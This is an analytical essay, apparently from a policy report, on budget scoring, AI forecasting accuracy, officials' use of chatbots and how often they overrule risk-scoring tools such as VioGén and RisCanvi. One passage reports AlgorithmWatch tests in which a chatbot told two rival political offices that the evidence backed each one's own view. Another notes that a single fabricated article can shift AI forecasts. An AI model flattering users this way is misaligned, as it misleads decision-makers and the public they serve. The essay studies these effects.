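Many conservatives think official estimates are biased the other way and understate how much tax cuts help the economy grow. Paul Ryan, who chaired the House Budget Committee, wanted official scores to include these effects, and House Republicans changed the rules in 2015 to require this for major bills. Sarin reports that the 2017 tax cuts would add $1.9tn to deficits without growth effects and $1.4tn with them. These figures differ somewhat from those Congress had when it voted.

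Sarin objects that the rule leaves out the annual bills that fund government departments, as well as smaller proposals such as the 2022 visa changes. She wants estimators to apply the same method to spending. That would be fairer, but it might not help the policies she favours, because the result depends on which growth effects estimators can model. When the JCT included growth effects for the child tax credit, the estimated cost rose because its model covered the reduction in work but not the later benefits to children.

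In the Netherlands, Wynia's Week's *De zwakke rekenmeesters van het CPB helpen GroenLinks-PvdA en benadelen JA21* similarly objects that the CPB assumes the same underlying growth trend for every party, however different their policies are. But the CPB does estimate long-run effects on employment, and these don't always favour the left. In 2025 it expected the VVD's plans to increase working hours by 1.2% and GroenLinks-PvdA's to reduce them by 3%. It expected JA21's to reduce them by 1.4%, partly because its household allowance would weaken the incentive to work.

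### Is an incomplete measure better than none?

A defender of these offices can reply that any common measure omits something, but that using one is still better than letting politicians make promises nobody checks. This is a convincing argument for having the costings. Without them, a party could claim to fund any promise through unspecified efficiency savings or its own growth forecast, and it could leave out costs as well as benefits.

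The reply is weaker when used to defend leaving out particular effects. The CPB says its results are most useful for comparing parties, because uncertainty about the economy matters less for differences between them. If growth is lower than expected, the tax-cutting party and the teacher-hiring party from the earlier example will both have less money than they planned. But leaving out the return on education affects only the teacher-hiring party's results. This makes the comparison between the two less reliable than either party's four-year budget figure.

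Elmendorf, the former CBO director, told the Treasury Committee that when there are many indicators, people can always point to the one they like. Estimating effects over a longer period also gives advocates more room to argue for generous assumptions, as with the twenty-year figures for tax enforcement. So estimators have good reason to be cautious about benefits that are distant or hard to measure.

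That caution doesn't justify counting a benefit as zero when there is good evidence for it. Zero is also an estimate, and when a model always uses it for the same kind of policy, parties learn to propose fewer policies of that kind. In the example, the teachers eventually bring in €1.5bn. Even a rough guess of €1bn, marked as uncertain, would be closer to that figure than the zero in the four-year result.

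## How AI forecasts and advice enter government decisions

The CPB, the Dutch government's economic forecasting agency, publishes ground rules that list many of the effects it leaves out, so political parties can tell what the agency's results omit. An official who uses an AI advisor rarely has such a list. The advisor can also affect a decision well before anyone asks it for a forecast.

Suppose a housing department is setting up a grant for home insulation. It has to read dozens of studies, 600 consultation responses and, later, 2,000 applications. An AI advisor could help at each stage.

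| Task | What the official sees | What she doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting evidence | Ten studies on insulation | Studies that the search missed or ranked eleventh |
| Summarising | Two pages on the consultation | Objections that the summary omits |
| Drafting options | Three possible schemes | Schemes that the system never proposed |
| Forecasting results | A 70% chance of meeting the target, with reasons | How far the figure would move with other wording or sources |
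| Ranking cases | Applications in order of priority | Why one household is 600th and not 400th |

The official can often fill a gap by opening more studies or repeating the forecast, but she may not know where to look. Gaps also carry over from one task to the next. If the search misses a study on the shortage of trained installers, the summary won't mention the shortage, all three schemes will assume that work can start at once, and the 70% will be too high. A colleague who checks the final memo against its cited sources will find nothing wrong. Ranking comes closest to settling the decision. If staff work down from the top and the money runs out after 500 homes, nobody reads the remaining applications.

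Small changes in a prompt can also affect a chatbot's answer. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, reports some small tests of this. A chatbot was asked to rate an argument for nuclear power on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave the argument 0.78 when the prompt credited it to a university economics institute, and 0.58 when the prompt credited the same words to a foundation that opposes nuclear power. The chatbot explained that such a foundation was unlikely to hold this view. Many people would instead give an argument more weight when an opponent concedes it.

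In another test, AlgorithmWatch had a chatbot answer emails written as if from two German political offices, asking what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supported. The chatbot favoured strong regulation when replying to the centre-left SPD and caution when replying to the centre-right CDU, with "medium" confidence each time. AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the two emails also expressed opposite worries, and the chatbot may have been responding to those. Either way, each office would have been told that the evidence supported its own opinion. AlgorithmWatch invented its prompts because governments release very few real ones. Some similar changes to the prompts made no difference to the answers.

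### How a forecasting system reaches a probability

Most AI forecasting systems are ordinary language models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with added software that guides them through the research. The user first needs a question precise enough for the answer to be scored, such as "Will the official inflation rate for December 2027 be above 3%?" rather than "Will inflation be high next year?"

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs some of the simplest systems, which it calls bots, and publishes their instructions. A bot searches for news on the question and gives a summary to an AI model. The model then writes down how much time is left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to a "no", and one that leads to a "yes". The instructions include a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. Finally, the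 model writes a probability.

The same model can give a different answer each time, so the bot makes five forecasts and combines them. Suppose they are 12%, 14%, 15%, 18% and 41%, which have a median of 15% and a mean of 20%. The 41% forecast hardly affects the median but raises the mean by about five points. An official who receives only the final figure can't tell that one forecast was far from the rest, or how the bot handled it.

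Commercial systems use more steps. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for material on each and filters out what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final number. Adding models doesn't always help. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, and that the best combinations use accurate models that make different errors. A single fake news article can also change the forecasts, according to *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026).

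### Accuracy against the best human forecasters

The newest direct comparison of bots and human forecasters is *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December 2026. It compared a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus with ten "Pros", people Metaculus selects for their forecasting records. The bots finished 0.26 points per question behind, a gap that could easily be chance. They had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

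The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the bots' probability for what happened and the Pros' probability. If the Pros gave 50% to an event that then occurred, a gap of 0.26 is equivalent to the bots giving it 49.9%, and a gap of 20 is equivalent to 41%. In the spring tournament, the Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half.

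The best individual forecasters are still human, but bots are catching up. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer. Bots also gained ground in the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament open to people and bots. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026. By August, a bot was leading the unfinished summer contest and bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, one of the competing companies.

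The other main test is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by autumn 2026 the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best AI system 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8. A forecaster who gave a 68.9% probability to each of a list of events that all happened would score 68.9, so even the best forecasters are far from certainty.

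The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, had already announced likely parity in July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The comparison is weakened because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure and not in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but its criticism is fair. Metaculus has its Pros and bots answer the same questions at the same time, so it doesn't need this adjustment, and it also finds almost no gap.

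Some of the skill that ForecastBench measures may come from copying market forecasts, since half of the overall score comes from questions on prediction platforms, where a system can see the current forecast. Dominus (2026) calculated in August that no entrant, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market price it was given. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots, so copying them can't explain the results there. An official asking about a local bus subsidy will seldom find a market price for the system to consult.

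Both tests use events that haven't happened yet, which makes them more reliable than tests on past events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that is asked, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to 100. If it has information that the test is taking place in 2025, it can deduce that the answer is no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes before 2026.

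The best AI systems are therefore about as accurate as the best people on questions of this kind. An official using a general-purpose chatbot gets slightly less accurate forecasts. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimated that such models were about six months behind the specialised systems.

### Why a good record says less about policy

Most of the questions behind these results are about the next few weeks or months. Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and what petrol would cost in April. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment notes that those with known answers are mostly short-term. Forecasters sometimes do poorly on developments with little precedent. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year,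 and it did so within months.

Policy advice also requires conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to think the systems still trail top superforecasters on conditional questions but expect gradual improvement. The institute is working on a new test.

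A second problem would remain even if forecasts were more accurate. The usual way of asking a conditional question can give a correct answer that misleads. Suppose a wage subsidy always lowers the chance of rising unemployment by 10 percentage points, from 90% to 80% in a recession and from 20% to 10% at other times. The chance of a recession is 30%. The government has an 80% chance of adopting the subsidy in a recession and a 20% chance otherwise.

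Unemployment rises in 54% of the cases where the government adopts the subsidy and in 27% of the cases where it doesn't. A system that reported these two figures would be accurate, but a minister who compared them would think the subsidy doubled the risk. The comparison is misleading because 63% of the cases with a subsidy are recessions, versus 10% of the cases without one.

The remedy is to make separate forecasts for a recession and for normal times, and compare the two policies within each. Real decisions involve more factors, and ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations. Alexander notes that forecasting every combination would be an absurd amount of work for people but might only mean a larger bill for using an AI system. Alexander adds that one or more companies have begun using a version of this method, but that researchers have yet to study its results. The original error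 could also return if the system omitted a relevant factor.

Forecasts of a policy's effects are hard to score because nobody observes what would have happened if the government had chosen differently. The Forecasting Research Institute is experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) instead estimates the missing outcome for five policy changes connected with a fact-checking system on the Chinese social network Weibo. It uses a statistical model to project what would have happened without each change, then grades forecasts against the difference between that projection and what did happen, which is itself an estimate.

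That test covers only whether an outcome rises, falls or stays about the same. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) uses prompts about what would have happened if a country had not introduced a given policy, and these also cover only the direction of change. A cost estimate needs an amount, so a system could correctly say that a childcare grant will raise spending and still be wrong about whether the budget can cover it.

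### A probability for 2040

In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander asked about a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and specifically how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system from the company FutureSearch answered 7%, citing 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of $8. The reasons given were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that products were at least five years from sale, and that few people would regularly use a nasal spray to prevent a mild illness.

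Preseen's system gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording. (Halving the number of colds is different from halving the number of people who catch one.)

This agreement is some evidence that the systems did a competent job. It is weaker evidence that the true chance is about 8%, because the systems may have relied on similar models and the same articles. But agreement is all anyone can check for now, and it could be enough for government officials to keep using the figure.

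Suppose a health agency is considering a $100m grant to the project, and halving colds would be worth $2bn. An official averages the two AI forecasts and writes "about 8%" in a memo. Eight per cent of $2bn is $160m, so the grant looks worthwhile. The following year another team applies, claiming its plan has a 20% chance of success, and reviewers ask why its estimate is so far above the accepted figure. The team lowers its claim or changes its target. By then other agencies have cited the 8% and AI systems find it when they search for evidence, so it has become a reference figure without any new evidence about colds.

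It is also the wrong estimate for deciding on the grant, because it gives the chance that colds would halve for any reason, and the agency needs to know how much the grant would raise that chance. If the chance is 8% with the grant and 7% without it, the grant adds only one percentage point, worth $20m, and the agency should turn it down.

If colds haven't halved by 2040, forecasts of 8% and 30% will both look reasonable, because one event is little evidence of whether a probability was right. People may also disagree about whether colds halved, because the United States has no routine count of them, as noted in the output of FutureSearch's system. An agency could check the system's record on hundreds of other forecasts, but most of those with known results would be short-term.

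Officials might ignore an AI forecast. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expects people to accept a precise probability more readily from a machine than from a person, but he did not defer to the machines himself. Two AI systems gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. Alexander's movement was campaigning for such a treaty, and he decided that the question was outside the systems' expertise. That may be right, but anyone who dislikes a forecast can give the same reason for ignoring it.

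A former UK Treasury adviser who now runs a forecasting organisation writes in *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* that a minister's office or a senior official will probably send back advice containing a raw percentage as too technical. The minister would then not see the number, but it could still influence them. An official could change "about 8%" to "unlikely to succeed", and the minister would have no reason to ask where the judgment came from.

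According to the same adviser, people who build AI forecasting tools for government find that officials often want help deciding which questions to ask. An AI advisor that provides this help has influence before it produces any probability. Harford also worries that officials who skip the work of forecasting miss the chance to think through possible futures with experts, which a good exercise makes them do. Offices with no time for such an exercise are the most likely to be tempted by an $8 answer.

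### What governments have disclosed

In April 2026 the White House's budget office listed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI across the US federal government. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that this was 70% more than in the last list from Joe Biden's administration. Several involve ranking people or applications. Part of the health department hired Palantir to scan grant applications and flag any that conflict with the administration's policies. The prison service is developing a system to assess how likely new inmates are to misbehave. The list also shows that the State Department has ended a programme that used AI to forecast mass killings of civilians.

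The total is a poor measure of influence because it combines plans with working systems, and 70 of the entries are for translation. Most descriptions are a single sentence, so a reader can't tell whether staff treat a flag on a grant application as a reason to look closer or as a rejection. An inventory also can't show how often people follow such output.

By summer 2025, more than 6,000 British officials were using Redbox, a chatbot built for the government, and sending it about 30,000 messages a week. Redbox and similar tools in Germany and Switzerland do research and summarise documents, and some can present the result as a Cabinet note. By October the British government was winding Redbox down, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot for free. The Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT access for 2,500 civil servants.

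HM Treasury also has a document retrieval tool called HERMeS, according to sources AlgorithmWatch lists. AI is therefore involved in selecting evidence inside a finance ministry. This doesn't show that the Treasury or the OBR uses AI to estimate policy costs.

Ministers' own use of AI is harder to trace. After a request from New Scientist, the British government released seven ChatGPT prompts by Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. In one, Kyle asked why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

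Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, mainly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot rough ideas, asks it to organise them and add two or three more, and usually repeats this four or five times. Yet his ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. Both statements could be true if the ministry counts only formal tasks as official use, but public records would then omit the use most likely to affect what a minister proposes.

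Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said he had tried an AI tool on a government pensions bill and was astonished by what it offered, "even down to specific wording". He did not name the tool, and his remarks don't show that any of its wording reached the bill.

Officials may have used a chatbot to set the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025, but this is only an inference. Observers worked out a formula that reproduced many of the rates, then found that several chatbots suggested the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits, though the chatbots also warned that it was extremely simplistic. AlgorithmWatch says officials seem to have taken the formula from a chatbot, but concedes that this is "admittedly unprovable". The formula is simple enough that officials could have devised it themselves. The resemblance is still a good reason to ask for the officials'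 prompts and drafts, which could show where the formula came from.

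## How often people overrule machine advice

Governments release few records of how officials use chatbots, so the best field evidence comes from older tools that score people for risk. Most of these tools are fixed formulas that add up the answers to a questionnaire, and unlike chatbots, they can't generate arguments for their results. But each gives a definite result that an official may have the power to change, and in a few places someone has counted how often officials do so.

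### Spanish police and the VioGén score

Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a woman is to suffer further violence from a partner or former partner she has reported. An officer fills in a form, which had 35 risk indicators in its 2019 version. The software weights the answers, adds them up and gives one of five risk levels, from "not appreciated" to "extreme".

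Martínez Garay (2025) explains in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* that this level automatically determines the minimum protection the police give the woman, from safety advice at the lowest level to a permanent guard at the highest. Officers may raise the level if they see a reason to, but they may not lower it.

Police officers in Spain seldom change the risk level assigned by the VioGén software. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that they keep it in 95% of cases. Eticas took that figure from a 2014 thesis rather than counting cases itself, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also traces it to a 2014 study. Officials gave about the same figure a decade later, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). They may have had a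 new count or been repeating the old one. Spain's Interior Ministry had replaced the risk assessment form at least twice between the two reports of the figure.

Eticas concludes that officers are "delegating their agency onto the system". It also writes at one point that 95% of officers chose not to alter the score. That is different from saying the score went unchanged in 95% of cases, since every officer could still change one score in twenty.

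Judges can see the same score when they decide whether to order a man to stay away or to jail him before trial, but they treat it differently. Martínez Garay's team interviewed nine of the 16 specialist judges in the Valencia region. The judges said they look at the score but never consider it binding, and that they weigh it alongside testimony, criminal records and medical reports. Most leave it to court staff to consult the application. These findings rest on the judges' own accounts. Appeal courts elsewhere in Spain disagree about how much weight the score deserves.

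The 95% figure applies to an older version of VioGén. In January 2025 the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the part of the interior ministry that runs the system, issued a new protocol for assessing risk. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) described this as a major overhaul that followed questions about the system's effectiveness.

### Prisoners, jobseekers and defendants

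Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Psychologists, social workers and other staff assess each prisoner about every six months, and the software rates the risk of outcomes such as violent reoffending as low, medium or high. About a hundred "validators" then decide whether the rating is right. Officials use the results when deciding on temporary release and parole, but may depart from them in either direction.

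Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, said the validators agree with the software "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. His figure is an estimate rather than a published count. Eticas' *e-Riscanvi*, however, says a team of professionals usually modifies or refines the result. Both could be true if the team mostly adjusts a prisoner's plan and leaves the risk level unchanged.

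RisCanvi also had no influence in many cases where it might have mattered. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reported that 79% of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, because staff had either not done one or had let it expire. The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025.

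Prisons in the rest of Spain have relied on a simpler formula for much longer. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) reports that staff still use a ten-factor table from 1993, and that more than 200 provincial court decisions cited it in 2024 as a compelling reason to grant or refuse release.

Poland had an even lower override rate. From 2014, its job centres used a computerised interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. Panoptykon's explanations included clerks' lack of time, fear of supervisors and belief that the computer was objective. Poland's constitutional court ruled against the legal basis of the profiling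 in 2018, and the government abolished it the following year.

American judges have been much more willing to depart from a score. A 2011 Kentucky law required them to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without a cash payment the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have been released without paying, but fewer than a third were at the first decision. The law changed judges' behaviour at first, but they gradually returned to their old habits.

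Officials who had the formal power to depart from a score did so in under 1% of cases in one place and in most cases in another. The Kentucky judges' decisions also show that a law telling officials to consider a tool does not by itself give the tool de facto authority.

### What a 95% agreement rate can hide

Suppose a tool answers 2,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 100 of them wrong. Three officials each review all 2,000.

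| Official | Tool's errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Mistakes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 of 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides 100 cases at random | 5 of 100 | 95 | 190 |
| Overrides only the errors | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third officials both agree with the tool 95% of the time. The second overrides 5% of the tool's wrong advice and makes the results much worse, while the third overrides all of it and makes the results perfect. The first official, who never overrides the tool, does better than the second.

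An official may agree with a tool without deferring to it. If she decides every case before looking at the screen and reaches the same answer as the tool in 95% of them, her record will be nearly the same as that of an official who clicks "accept" without reading. Martínez Cristóbal argues that VioGén and RisCanvi have led professionals to disregard their own judgement because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. The agreement rates are consistent with this claim but cannot establish it.

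Following VioGén's lowest rating is usually reasonable. Martínez Garay reports a study that followed 407 women for three months. The software had rated 211 of them at no appreciable risk, and only three of those women reported a new offence. An officer who raised a few of these ratings at random would almost certainly have missed all three.

The software rated risk too high much more often than too low. It had put the remaining 196 women at some level of risk, and 179 of them reported nothing new. Police protection may have prevented some attacks, and some women may not have gone back to the police. Still, many of these ratings were probably too high. The 2019 rules don't let officers lower ratings, which partly explains a low override rate.

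Errors at the bottom of the scale are rare but can be fatal. The New York Times found that VioGén had rated 55 of 98 murdered women at negligible or low risk. But about 87% of active cases were at those two levels in 2021, so they accounted for a smaller share of the killings than of the cases. In figures Martínez Garay cites for earlier killings, the victims made up 0.01% of cases at the lowest level and 0.32% of those rated high. It would be hard for any officer to pick out the roughly one woman in 10,000 at the lowest level who would be killed.

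For RisCanvi, published figures allow a rough upper limit on how many errors the validators catch. A 2014 report found that the software had rated 77% of those who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not as low risk. A later analysis of the same data found that 82% of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. (AlgorithmWatch describes the 77% as the share of flagged prisoners who reoffended, which would contradict the 82%. Eticas seems to have turned a fraction around in the same way when it says that 42.7% of flagged prisoners did not reoffend.)

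These figures imply that about 11% of prisoners reoffended. Out of 1,000 prisoners, the software would flag 383 who did not reoffend and miss 25 who did, which makes 408 errors. Validators who change 5% of ratings would change 50, so even if every change corrected an error, they would correct only about 12% of the errors.

This limit is harsher than it looks because it judges ratings in hindsight. A prisoner with a 30% chance of reoffending will probably not reoffend, but rating him medium risk was not a mistake. A validator also could not have known which prisoners would not reoffend. The 95% and the accuracy figures come from different years as well. A fairer test would count only the errors that a careful person could have spotted.

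One such error is known. *Informe Tiresias* (2024) is an audit of RisCanvi that the data firm Dribia carried out for the Catalan government. According to Euronews (2024), the audit found no serious bias by age, gender or nationality, but it did find that the software failed to detect that prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. Validators can see the prison record, so how often they raised these prisoners' ratings would be far more informative than how often they agree with the software overall.

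Forensic doctors sometimes reassess a woman's risk for a judge using the same form as the police, which is the closest thing to a test of VioGén. Of 117 reassessments between March 2021 and March 2022, 45.3% kept the police level, 34.2% raised it and 20.5% lowered it. The doctors' result differed from the police level in more than half the cases, while police officers changed VioGén's rating in about one in twenty.

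The two rates aren't directly comparable, since judges ask for a second assessment mainly in difficult cases. The doctors also have better information, because they can interview the accused, judge whether anyone has a mental disorder, and see the woman when she may be calmer and able to recall more. The differences suggest that people often reach another result when they have more time and information, but a difference doesn't mean that the officer made a mistake. VioGén had about 73,000 active cases in July 2022, so only a small share of women get a second assessment.

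Override counts also miss disagreement that officials express through their answers on the form. The officers Martínez Garay interviewed said that nearly every item requires a judgement, such as whether a man's jealousy is "exaggerated". An officer who thinks a woman is in danger can answer the doubtful items in ways that produce a higher risk level, without overriding anything. The record would show agreement even though the officer had largely determined the result.

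Some evidence suggests that officials are right to rely on these tools. In RisCanvi's 16-month trial, the reliability of predictions rose from 67% with professional judgement alone to 75% with the software, according to the Catalan authorities. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) asked members of the public, students and professionals, including some who use such a tool at work, to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison within two years. Their predictions were more accurate with a machine-learning version of RisCanvi than without it. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, considers it about as accurate as human experts and somewhat more lenient. If so, approving its ratings without scrutiny may, on average, do prisoners less harm than ignoring them.

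### Experiments with planted mistakes

Researchers can measure what the field records leave out by deliberately giving people wrong advice. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School did this with a chatbot in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). In three experiments, 1,372 participants worked on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

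Participants could choose whether to consult the chatbot, and did so on more than half of the puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and a wrong one on others. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was correct, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, including when it had misled them.

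Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using intuition or deliberate thought. The 15-point drop is the important result. If people had checked the chatbot's answers, a wrong one should have done little damage, because they could have solved the puzzle as well as the people who had no chatbot.

People might keep relying on such a tool because it can raise their average score despite its errors. If a chatbot is right with probability q and people behave as they did in this experiment, access to it changes their average score by 25q − 15(1 − q) points. This is a gain whenever the chatbot is right more than 37.5% of the time. At 95% accuracy, the average gain is 23 points, even though users would still score an average of 15 points lower when the chatbot was wrong.

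In the later experiments, wrong advice still lowered accuracy when people had little time, and also when they were paid for right answers and got immediate feedback. People who trusted AI more deferred to it more often, as did people who enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on reasoning tests.

Puzzles are a simplified version of an official's work. The participants had no professional knowledge of the subject, and nobody else suffered if they were wrong. A tax official would probably notice some mistakes about tax that a member of the public would miss. But a forecast or a summary of 600 consultation responses takes much longer to check than the price of a ball, which anyone can check with simple arithmetic.

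Before people can follow an AI advisor, they have to choose one. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, recruited 121 people in the US and the UK and used a questionnaire to measure what they valued. The participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For each dilemma, three AI advisors replied:

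- one recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, for reasons based on those values
- one recommended the same option for reasons based on a competing value
- one argued from the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

So the third advisor might tell someone who put family first that the extra money was the best way to care for the children. Participants chose this advisor 40% of the time, about eight percentage points more often than the one that matched them on both counts and ten more than the one that shared only their conclusion.

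This counts against the idea that people only want an AI to confirm what they already think. But it also suggests how an advisor could gain influence over someone who disagrees with it. If people prefer to consult a system that speaks in terms of their values, they may consider its advice even when it recommends something they would otherwise reject. The study did not test whether people would follow the recommendation or notice if it was wrong.

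Participants then considered the same advisors for new tasks. An advisor could consult on the task, draft a message for them to review, or act on their behalf. Participants could also choose no advisor, which they did 12% of the time for consultation and 38% of the time for acting. Their preference for the advisor that shared only their reasons also weakened.

In these hypothetical tasks, people were about three times as likely to refuse when the AI would act for them as when it would only advise. An official who would never let a system decide may still be happy to ask it what to do. If she then accepts its answers as readily as Shaw and Nave's participants did, her refusal to delegate will make little difference.

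### When people resist the machine

Other experiments have found that people are reluctant to rely on machine advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or on human ones. One task was to forecast how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including some mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's.

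People can also respond badly to a machine simply because they know it is one. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which people played a repeated cooperation game with a human or a bot. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when players learned they were playing with a bot.

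The main evidence on public officials comes from the Netherlands. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in which people made a decision about teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people defer more to machines, then when other information casts doubt on the prediction, they should follow it more often if they think it came from an algorithm. They didn't in the first experiment, which had 605 participants, or in either of the others.

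The second experiment, with 904 participants, did find selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits what one already believes. Participants were more likely to accept a negative prediction about a teacher when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm.

People often cite this work as proof that officials follow algorithms selectively, but the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and used a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants might also differ from the public in other ways.

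Selective adherence matters for de facto authority because it can look like independence. An official who accepts advice when she likes it and rejects it when she doesn't will have a respectable override rate, but the tool then supports decisions she already wanted to make and has little control over them. She will correct errors that contradict her beliefs and miss those that fit them.

Differences in experimental design may explain why these findings differ from Shaw and Nave's. Dietvorst and his colleagues showed people the model's mistakes before asking them to choose, whereas a wrong chatbot answer looks much like a right one until someone checks it. The Dutch experiments compared an algorithm with a human expert, while Shaw and Nave compared a chatbot with no help at all. People could therefore rely too much on a chatbot without trusting it more than they would trust a person. The comparison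 with a human expert matters less for the question of authority, because an adviser whose mistakes nobody corrects has effective control whether or not a human adviser would have had it too.

### What makes people defer

Workload is the condition that comes up most often in the field. Eticas cites a 2020 report that Spanish officers relied more on VioGén's automatic result when the pandemic increased their work, though it had no data on what this meant for the women concerned. The Polish clerks were also short of time. Doctors in the Valencia region said they had enough staff to reassess urgent cases, but judges there said they seldom asked them to, mainly because of a staff shortage. The police score is likely to stand if judges believe that no one is available to check it.

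Access to other information seems to matter at least as much, because people who already have some basis for their own decision can more easily reject a score. A Spanish officer has the woman's account and often little else, while a judge also hears from the accused and from lawyers who dispute the other side's case. Kentucky's judges had years of experience setting bail, and strong habits. The Valencian judges who gave VioGén the least weight thought it would be most useful to colleagues new to the work.

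Advice is also easier to overrule when people know how the tool works. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, a critical audit based on interviews and public data, found that lawyers and psychologists who deal with RisCanvi often don't fully understand it. They can still disagree with a rating but will find it hard to say which factor produced it or why that factor is misleading in a particular case.

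The effect of blame depends on which mistakes other people can see. A judge may face public anger if she releases a defendant with a low score and he commits a crime, but if she detains one who would have behaved, nobody will know it was a mistake. In Kentucky, the recommendation was usually to release, so fear of blame gave judges a reason to depart from it. Polish clerks had the opposite incentive, because they might have to explain to a supervisor why they had changed a profile.

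A Spanish officer who leaves a low score alone can say that she followed the protocol. She could also protect herself by raising it, since that can hardly harm the woman. Officers seldom do this, which suggests that fear of blame isn't their only motive, and that the extra police work or simple agreement with the score also influences them. Lowering a score is more dangerous. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which officers reduced a woman's rating from "low" to "not appreciated" without further inquiries, and a court later found against the ministry for failing to protect her properly.

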